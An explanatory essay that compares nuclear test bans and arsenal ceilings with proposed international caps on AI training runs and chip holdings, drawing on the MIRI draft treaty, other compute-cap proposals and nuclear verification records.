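# Nuclear Test Bans and Arsenal Ceilings as Precedents for Limits on AI Compute

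## The two kinds of nuclear limit and the two kinds of compute limit

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements by which states have limited their nuclear weapons. Most of these agreements bind the United States and the Soviet Union, or Russia as its successor. Serious negotiation began after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and produced two kinds of limit over the following decades. Some treaties restrict the nuclear explosions that states set off to test weapon designs, while others restrict how many missiles, launchers or warheads a state may keep.

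Proposed limits on compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems, come in two kinds, as nuclear limits do. Some would cap the size of a single training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Others would cap the number of specialised chips that a company or country holds. Nuclear treaties are the obvious source of precedents, if only because there are so many. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than fifty years, and two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War.

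An event limit forbids or caps an act, such as an explosion or a training run. A stock limit caps how many of a thing a party may hold. Baker sorts nuclear treaties in much the same way, into test bans and arms limitation treaties, and adds a third group, nonproliferation treaties, in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them.

### Limits on explosions

Governments measure the size of a nuclear explosion by its yield, the energy it releases, in kilotons of TNT. Four treaties restrict nuclear explosions.

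| Treaty | Parties | What it limits | In force today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed August 1963 | United States, United Kingdom and Soviet Union at first; now more than 120 states | Any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Yes, since October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed July 1974 | United States and Soviet Union (now Russia) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Yes, since December 1990 |
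| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed May 1976 | United States and Soviet Union (now Russia) | Underground explosions for peaceful purposes: 150 kilotons for one explosion, 1,500 for a group | Yes, since December 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, opened for signature September 1996 | 187 signatories, 178 ratifications (May 2025) | Every nuclear explosion | No |

The 1963 treaty restricts nuclear tests by location. It bans explosions of any yield in the air, in space or at sea, but allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory (NTI, *Partial Test Ban Treaty*). The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a complete ban but gave it up because they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Testing then moved underground. More than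 120 states have joined the treaty, according to the Nuclear Museum, but France and China never did (Glaser, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*).

The 1974 treaty limits the size of nuclear tests. Its first article, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints a statement by Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation in Vienna, that 500 tonnes of TNT is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. On that figure, the treaty's ceiling is high, at about nine Hiroshima bombs. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. It runs in five-year terms that renew automatically unless one side gives notice.

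The 1974 threshold treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. This gap mattered because, according to the official summary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is essentially the same as that of a weapon. A 1976 White House statement, in the Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, therefore called the threshold treaty incomplete without its companion treaty on peaceful explosions.

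The companion treaty applies the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion and defines when several explosions count as one group. Each must follow the last by no more than five seconds, and it must be possible to link their positions with straight lines of at most 40 kilometres each. A group may total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if it exceeds 150 kilotons, the other side must be able to identify and measure every explosion in it. Any cap on training runs needs a similar definition of what counts as one run, since a developer can pause a run, resume it or build one run on the results of another.

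The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, regardless of place or size. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 have, according to the US Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023. The catalogue, updated in September 2025, still lists the United States as a party to the three older treaties.

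### Limits on arsenals

A long-range nuclear weapon has two main parts, a warhead that explodes and a delivery vehicle that carries it. The delivery vehicles in these treaties are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. A launcher is the silo, tube or truck that a missile is launched from.

| Treaty | Parties | What it limits | In force today? |
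|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | No new construction of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | No; lapsed |
| SALT II, 1979 | United States and Soviet Union | 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | No; never ratified |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States and Soviet Union (later Russia) | No ground-launched ballistic or cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | No; in force 1988–2019 |
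| START I, 1991 | United States and Soviet Union (later Russia) | 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads | No; in force 1994–2009 |
| New START, 2010 | United States and Russia | 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,550 deployed warheads | No; in force 2011 to 5 February 2026 |

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The table leaves out the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which the United States left in 2002; START II, which never took effect; and the short Moscow Treaty of 2002.

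Negotiators capped different things over time. SALT I stopped one kind of construction. SALT II set an overall limit and, within it, lower limits for missiles that carry several warheads, each able to strike a different target. Mayhew and colleagues list these lower limits as 1,200 launchers for such missiles, at most 820 of them for land-based missiles, and a combined 1,320 for those launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The extra limits made sense because a missile with many warheads counted the same toward the overall limit as a missile with one. START I capped both warheads and the vehicles that carried them.

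New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is about a quarter of START I's 6,000, but the comparison is loose because the two treaties used different counting rules, which decide how much each item adds to a party's total. The 1,550 limit covers only deployed warheads. Baker describes a deployed weapon as one that is ready to launch, such as a warhead on a usable missile, so a warhead in a warehouse usually doesn't count. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that both countries have reserve warheads they could load onto existing missiles.

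The INF Treaty instead set the permitted number at zero for a whole class of missile. According to Glaser, the parties destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles to reach that limit.

Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the end of New START left the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons. Russian officials said that month that they would keep to the treaty's central limits as long as the United States did. Three of the four test treaties are in force, but none of the five ceilings is. This difference is at least partly due to politics and cannot by itself prove that event limits are more durable.

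### Training, inference, chips and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets these weights. In the basic procedure, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this a great many times, and the result is a file of weights.

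Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the work that training took. The total can still be large, because a popular model answers many questions. Some forms of training also include inference, because the model first produces attempts at a task and the program then adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts scored.

Both activities run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers install them in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and cabling to keep many chips working at once. To train a large model, developers connect thousands of chips with fast links so that they work as one machine. Baker limits his lessons for AI to this large-scale training, partly because he thinks it is easier to verify than other kinds.

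Two units with similar names measure compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, so total FLOP measures how much work a training run took. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip, or a whole stock of chips, can work. The two are related like miles and miles per hour. Nvidia's H100 chip, with a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up sixteen binary digits), is a convenient yardstick. A stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents has the combined speed of 10,000 H100s, whatever mixture of chips it contains.

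One identity connects the two units:

**total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × time**

The fraction is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

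The same run would take 900 days with 1,000 chips and nine days with 100,000, if the fraction stayed at 40 per cent. But the fraction may well fall as the number of chips grows, because more of them have to exchange data.

A stock limit on compute also constrains events, because the size of a training run depends partly on how many chips the developer has. A ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents would still allow a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 40 per cent of top speed the run would occupy every permitted chip for about 292 days. A cap on the run itself limits the total computation and leaves the developer free to choose how to reach it, including how many chips to own.

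### The pairing to be tested

The natural comparison is between training runs and nuclear explosions, and between chips and launchers. This is a hypothesis, and it may hold for some parts of a treaty but not others.

The first match, between limits on nuclear tests and caps on training runs, is fairly good. An explosion and a training run each have a beginning and an end, and a single number can express the size of each. Both are also closely tied to developing something new. States that support the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty value it for "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", according to a declaration reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A training cap would similarly aim to constrain the development of more capable models. The 1974 treaty is the closest precedent because a cap in FLOP is also a threshold on size.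 Baker's example of an AI agreement uses such a threshold, requiring advance approval from an independent safety auditor for runs above some high level of compute.

After a nuclear test, a state has new knowledge but must still build the warheads, whereas a training run produces the finished model. In that sense, training resembles testing and production combined, so a rule that stops it may prevent more than a test ban did.

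The match between chips and launchers is weaker. Launchers do not produce test explosions, and the number of silos a country has does not determine the yield of the bombs it tests, so the nuclear powers could negotiate test bans and ceilings separately. Chips do produce training runs, by the identity above, so a limit on chips also constrains runs.

An intercontinental missile launcher also has hardly any civilian use, while the same AI chip can train a dangerous model, translate a contract or screen molecules for a drug company. Uranium and plutonium are more like chips because they are used in both power stations and bombs. Baker implies this when he lists the need to check nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the likely similarities between nuclear and AI verification. Such checks are done under the nonproliferation treaties, which require states without nuclear weapons to declare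 their nuclear material and let international inspectors check the accounts. The inspectors look for material diverted to weapons, but they do not enforce a cap on a country's civilian fuel. SALT and START are therefore the closer precedent for an agreed number that two rivals may not exceed, even though what they counted was much less like a chip.

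## What AI proposals have taken from the nuclear treaties

Several groups have drafted international limits on AI compute, and the drafts borrow openly from arms control. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It sets out a treaty article by article and discusses earlier treaties with similar provisions. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can do so safely. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

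### The MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. The draft separately caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. No treaty could now stop people from running the many large models whose weights developers have published, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

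The draft also requires any chip cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The threshold determines which clusters a country must declare but doesn't limit how many it may have. In that respect the rule is more like the accounting of uranium and plutonium under the nonproliferation treaties than the ceilings of SALT and START.

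The chip rule backs up the training cap. Sixteen H100s at top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40 per cent of top speed, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. A developer who stayed below the chip threshold to avoid monitoring would therefore be too slow to break the training cap, unless they could combine several small clusters.

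Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap on training. They argue that a figure such as the treaty's 150 kilotons avoids disputes over what a verbal standard means. They add that the treaty at least somewhat hindered work on larger "city buster" warheads, as a training cap would hinder work on more capable models. They do not document this effect on warheads, so the treaty is better evidence that rivals can agree on a numerical limit than that the limit changed which weapons they built.

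MIRI's cap is also lower than the amount of compute some developers already use for training, and Scher and colleagues cite two other treaties as precedents for this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of their largest ships, which it listed by name. START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Both treaties removed existing weapons, but the training cap would leave in use the 50 to 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. This makes it closer to SALT I's freeze on new launchers. A freeze is easier to accept than a reduction, but it does not reduce whatever risk the existing models carry.

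START I and the naval treaty appear again as precedents for the chip rule because both required the parties to tell each other what they held. The naval powers exchanged inventories of their largest ships, and the parties to START I exchanged the locations of their declared strategic weapons.

### Two ways of governing the same cap

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a parallel version of the draft, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training thresholds and limit of 16 H100-equivalents but puts different people in charge.

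The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Each party has one vote in its conference, and a 15-seat council oversees its work. Five seats go to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten to elected states. Most council decisions need a simple majority. The version by Scher and colleagues has an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. Both must agree to new decisions, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions.

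Under the website version, a developer may start a run of, say, 10²³ FLOP if the agency has not responded after 30 days, although the agency can extend its review. Under the two-power version, inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country could therefore stop any medium-sized run in the world by withholding its signature.

The two versions follow different nuclear models. Scher and colleagues note that the INF Treaty and the START treaties left verification to the parties themselves, which made sense when there were only two. An agency with a wide membership is closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities around the world. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version notes that an AI agency would have to start from nothing, whereas the IAEA was more than a decade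 old when states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and could take on the inspections.

### The other compute caps

Miotti (2023) proposed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP before the MIRI draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. He called it a "moratorium threshold" and proposed regulation for systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. He took some principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and his preamble closely follows the NPT's. It replaces the NPT's references to the devastation nuclear war would bring to mankind, and the need to make every effort to avert it, with references to a disaster caused by advanced AI.

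His ban is broader than MIRI's because it covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. A ban on possession is a stock limit set at zero, as in the INF Treaty. If states applied it to existing models, they would have to withdraw all of the 50 to 100 models mentioned above, including those whose weights anyone can download.

Miotti's text has much less detail on enforcement. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of chips, then negotiate in good faith to set up an agency that could check the reports. The NPT also left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA, but the IAEA already existed. A companion paper, Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), pairs the cap with a multinational institution that would do research on advanced AI under international governance.

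Three proposals from 2025 set higher caps: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected these thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU*. The table adds Miotti's 2023 treaty and converts speeds into H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

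| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Processing speed banned above | Processing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
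| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000) |

The highest training cap is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-R1, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. All three models would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but fit under one of 10²⁵. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run 200 times as large as the one for gpt-oss-120B. Confident public estimates exist for only some models, so this comparison cannot show how close the largest commercial runs have come to the higher caps.

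Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 10²⁵ FLOP can produce today. For the same reason, their draft restricts research on better methods, which a test ban did not need to do. They describe their numbers as best guesses and admit that nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

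*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre both propose caps on training compute and processing speed. If the speed cap applies to the chips used for training, it is the tighter of the two for a run of a few months. At the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s allowed by *A Narrow Path*, a run that reached the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, even at full speed without interruption. In 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the chips would complete only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the training cap. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, so the same calculation gives about 30 per cent.

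These speed limits differ from the arsenal ceilings in SALT and START because none of the thresholds in the table caps a country's total chip holdings. A limit of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents only makes sense for a single facility or system, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The closest measure to an arsenal ceiling is a limit on chip production, which slows the growth of the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten found such limits in the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues.

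### Whether nuclear verification carries over

A cap is of little use if the parties cannot check compliance. Baker examined this problem two years before the MIRI draft and found no earlier comparison of nuclear weapons and AI that had looked closely at verification. For each of his three groups of treaties, he identified the strongest verification system that states had widely implemented and found no major violations that it had missed.

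| Treaty group | Strongest system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | IAEA inspections with an "Additional Protocol", which gives inspectors wider access | Detected undeclared nuclear activity in Iran |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | Data exchange and on-site inspection under INF, START I and New START | One allegation of a secret, serious violation: a Russian missile that the INF Treaty banned |
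| Test bans | International Monitoring System, a planned network of about 300 sensor stations | Detected all six known North Korean tests |

The verification record is good but includes few hard cases. North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and announced its tests, so detecting them is little evidence of how well the sensors would detect a test that a state tried to hide. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have kept far more strategic weapons than a treaty allowed. Baker concludes that the systems for checking arms limits are in this sense untested, although the lack of attempts may mean that both sides expected to be caught. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under an Additional Protocol, and it denies having done so.

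Another problem is that nobody can count violations that stayed secret. Baker answers that states usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and both motives give them a reason to reveal that they have succeeded. This is less reassuring for AI, because a company or government might get most of the benefit of a forbidden model by using it in secret.

Before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's weaker inspection system mostly covered facilities that states had declared, and it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. The IAEA's failure to detect it persuaded governments to give inspectors more power.

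Baker then asks, for each of the main obstacles to verification for AI, whether states had accepted a nuclear system that faced an equal or greater difficulty, and whether that system had worked. Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspections would be expensive, but he roughly estimates that their direct cost would be below or near what states already accept for nonproliferation. There is no legal tradition of inspecting AI chips, but nuclear inspection also began small. The IAEA first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

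Baker's optimism depends on two conditions, which he calls "tall orders". First, someone must develop secure, affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing users' secrets. Second, states must set up an early, incomplete verification system with flexible legal powers, so that they can close its gaps quickly once the political will exists.

Most of the technical difficulty lies in the first condition. Nuclear inspectors count missiles and weigh containers, but they have never had to establish what calculation a computer performed, and Baker lists this among the main differences between the two cases. His method is also weak because it shows that states overcame each obstacle in at least one treaty, while an AI agreement would have to overcome all of them at once.

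Later work has made the first condition somewhat less demanding. In 2023, Baker relied on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of activity that reveals tampering. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and verification studies, several of which add checks from outside the chip. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. If one method failed, another might still catch the violation.

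Koopmanschap and Barten report that finding undeclared chips has received less attention. They list no method for it in the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. This omission is serious because early nuclear inspections missed undeclared facilities.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. This objection is strong against a treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they use FLOP as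 a substitute for the capability limits they would prefer. That makes the cap easier to verify but only loosely connected to the danger.

### Feasibility and success

Scher and colleagues write that a precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". To show that the plan would be effective, they rely mostly on arguments about AI itself.

Most of the precedents in this section are evidence about whether limits are feasible. The 1974 treaty shows that two hostile states could agree on a numerical limit for an event. The Washington Naval Treaty and START I show that states will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. None of this is evidence that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep dangerous models from appearing. Baker's study contains evidence about success only in detecting violations, and a verification system can detect every violation of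 a limit that is set at the wrong level.

There is also little precedent for banning something before it exists. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They acknowledge that the protocol is not meant to stop everyone from testing such a weapon or building one by accident, and their own proposed treaty would have to do both. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after seeing what the weapons could do. Baker expects states to be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI while its dangers seem more speculative.

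The NPT has the clearest record of results. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel still acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Many people would call that a success for a nuclear treaty, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By their standard, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed.

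## What each kind of limit holds back

A limit's success depends partly on what it restrains. Arms control specialists distinguish limits on how many weapons a state has from limits on what those weapons can do. The same distinction helps show what a developer could still do under a training cap and under a chip cap.

### Qualitative and quantitative limits

A quantitative limit caps the number of weapons or their parts, while a qualitative limit restricts a property, such as a missile's range. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course, gives New START as an example of a quantitative limit and the INF Treaty as a qualitative one.

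Test bans usually count as qualitative limits because a state needs test explosions to be confident in an advanced new type of warhead, but can build more warheads of a tested type without them. Arsenal ceilings usually count as quantitative limits because a state can comply by keeping fewer weapons, and it may replace those it keeps with better ones.

Two treaties fit this division less well. The 1974 threshold of 150 kilotons was a numerical limit on the power of each explosion, but each side could set off any number of explosions below it. According to Scher and colleagues, its purpose was to hinder work on larger warheads, which is a qualitative aim. The INF Treaty defined the missiles it covered by their range and set the permitted number at zero. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium uses it as an example of a qualitative treaty, but also calls total elimination a quantitative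 limit, so the INF Treaty belongs in both classes.

How much each treaty achieved depended on how much stronger a state could still become without breaking the rules. Under the 1974 treaty, a state could test smaller warheads and build any number of them. Under the INF Treaty, it could put missiles of the banned ranges on ships and aircraft. Under New START, it could modernise its missiles as long as it kept the total down.

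### Testing after 1963

The 1963 treaty moved most testing underground but did not reduce it for long, according to yearly counts from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the test ban.

| Year | All tests | Soviet Union | United States | Britain, France and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 | 16 | 32 | 7 |
| 1958 | 116 | 34 | 77 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
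| 1961 | 71 | 59 | 10 | 2 |
| 1962 | 178 | 79 | 96 | 3 |
| 1963 | 50 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| 1964 | 60 | 9 | 45 | 6 |
| 1965 | 58 | 14 | 38 | 6 |

The fall from 178 tests in 1962 to 50 in 1963 overstates how much the treaty restricted testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had paused testing from late 1958 until 1961, and 1962 was an exceptional year soon after the pause ended. The average was 57 tests a year from 1955 to 1958 and 59 a year in 1964 and 1965. The United States tested about twice as often after the treaty as before, averaging about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 46 a year from 1964 to 1969, based on the figures in *U.S. Nuclear Tests (1945-1992)*.

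Underground tests were usually smaller than atmospheric ones. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* lists 50 French atmospheric tests with a combined yield of 10 megatons and 160 underground tests with a combined yield of 4 megatons, or averages of 200 and 25 kilotons per test. China's averages were about 950 kilotons in the atmosphere and 68 kilotons underground. Neither country had joined the 1963 treaty, so these figures show a difference between the two kinds of testing rather than an effect of the treaty.

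Smaller tests were still enough for a great deal of design work. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) reprints a US National Academy of Sciences table that matches test yields to what a state can learn from them. In the highest category, which starts at 20 kilotons, an experienced state can develop and fully test new boosted weapons, which use a little nuclear fusion to make a fission bomb more powerful, and new thermonuclear weapons, in which one nuclear explosion sets off a second stage. States could therefore still develop both types underground, and much of that work could continue under the 150-kiloton threshold, although neither superpower could then test a larger warhead at full power.

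A complete test ban is much more restrictive. Only North Korea has tested in this century, even though the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not in force. How much a ban restricts a state depends on how much that state has already tested. A newcomer might trust a simple fission bomb without a test, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb. But it probably could not be confident in a thermonuclear warhead light enough for a long-range missile without several tests of more than a kiloton each, which other states would very likely detect.

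Under a test ban, states with long testing records can keep the advanced weapons they have. In a 2012 study quoted by the Arms Control Association, the National Academy of Sciences judged these states unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had tested. The association concludes that a ban makes new designs "more difficult, although not impossible". It campaigns for the treaty, but its claim is modest and the Academy's study supports it.

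### Keeping warheads without testing them

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, shortly before Congress imposed a moratorium. It replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme that uses computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check that existing warheads still work. Some of the experiments are subcritical, which means they put nuclear material under extreme conditions but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

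The main negotiating powers agree that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty allows subcritical experiments, which do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and bans hydronuclear tests, which start one but release very little energy. The ban therefore rests on a physical difference. No comparable boundary separates a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP from one of 10²⁴, so negotiators have to choose a training cap by judgement.

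The US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999, when stewardship was unproven and doubts about it were part of the debate. According to the Arms Control Association, stewardship has since worked better than its planners expected. Brandon Williams, who runs the US nuclear weapons agency, told Congress in 2025 that the deployed stockpile had remained safe and effective without explosive tests. He advised against resuming them.

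Stewardship was an expensive substitute for testing. The agency requested $5.3 billion for weapons activities in fiscal 1999 and $7.6 billion in fiscal 2013, both in 2010 dollars, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing Index* (2012). These totals also include work other than replacing tests.

Williams credited the programme's success to data from past tests, of which the United States had conducted 1,030. A ban that starts after one side has collected so much data preserves that side's lead. A training cap could have a similar effect, because companies that had already trained models above it would keep them, while newcomers could not legally train their own.

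### What caps on runs and chips restrain

A training cap is mainly a qualitative limit, since it is meant to hold down the abilities of the most capable model. It relies on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate training compute to a model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are). Compute can serve as a proxy for capability because loss falls fairly predictably as compute rises, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

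A chip cap is a quantitative limit on everything a developer does with its chips, including training, experiments and inference. The largest possible training run depends on how the developer divides the chips among these uses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4. At that ratio, a company with 10,000 H100s would have 2,000 for training, enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed. If it stopped serving customers, it could train on all 10,000 and complete a run five times as large under the same cap.

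The next table shows what different stocks of chips can do at 40 per cent of top speed. It uses MIRI's two training caps.

| H100-equivalents held | New models at the 10²⁴ cap in one year | Time to use 10²³ FLOP on an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 125 | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 1,250 | 42 minutes |

A training cap does not limit how many runs a developer can do just under the cap, just as the 1974 treaty did not limit the number of tests. A chip cap does limit the number, since a tenth of the chips allows a tenth of the runs. A hundred models at the training cap are not equivalent to one model a hundred times larger, but a developer can use the extra runs to find better training methods. MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting methods, which neither cap does. The runs it monitors may use only techniques from an approved list.

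**Heavy post-training of an existing model.** Post-training is any training that follows the long initial run, for example to make a model better at reasoning or programming. A cap that applies only to the initial run would not limit it. MIRI's separate cap on further training of existing models is meant to close this gap, and is the only numerical ban on post-training in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. *A Narrow Path* would also regulate post-training, but the comparison gives no figure.

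A chip cap hardly restrains post-training on this scale, because even 1,000 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in three days. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need about six months. A FLOP cap may also miss some important changes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the training that helps a model benefit from longer reasoning can be very small and still improve performance significantly. Post-training is a little like modifying a warhead within the range of designs a state has already tested, which is the kind of weapons work a test ban restrains least.

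**More compute at inference.** A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights. The model may reason for longer before it answers, or produce many attempts from which a program picks the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough rule for comparing this with a larger training run:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

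Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer. This would improve performance about as much as using 600 times more compute in pre-training, the long initial training run. The model would comply with the lowest cap in the proposals, but it might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to the highest cap.

This is an upper estimate for most tasks. Ord expects the largest gains where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to work it out. He also notes that many techniques reach a point where more inference brings no improvement. But the amount of inference needed to reach that point was already growing when he wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

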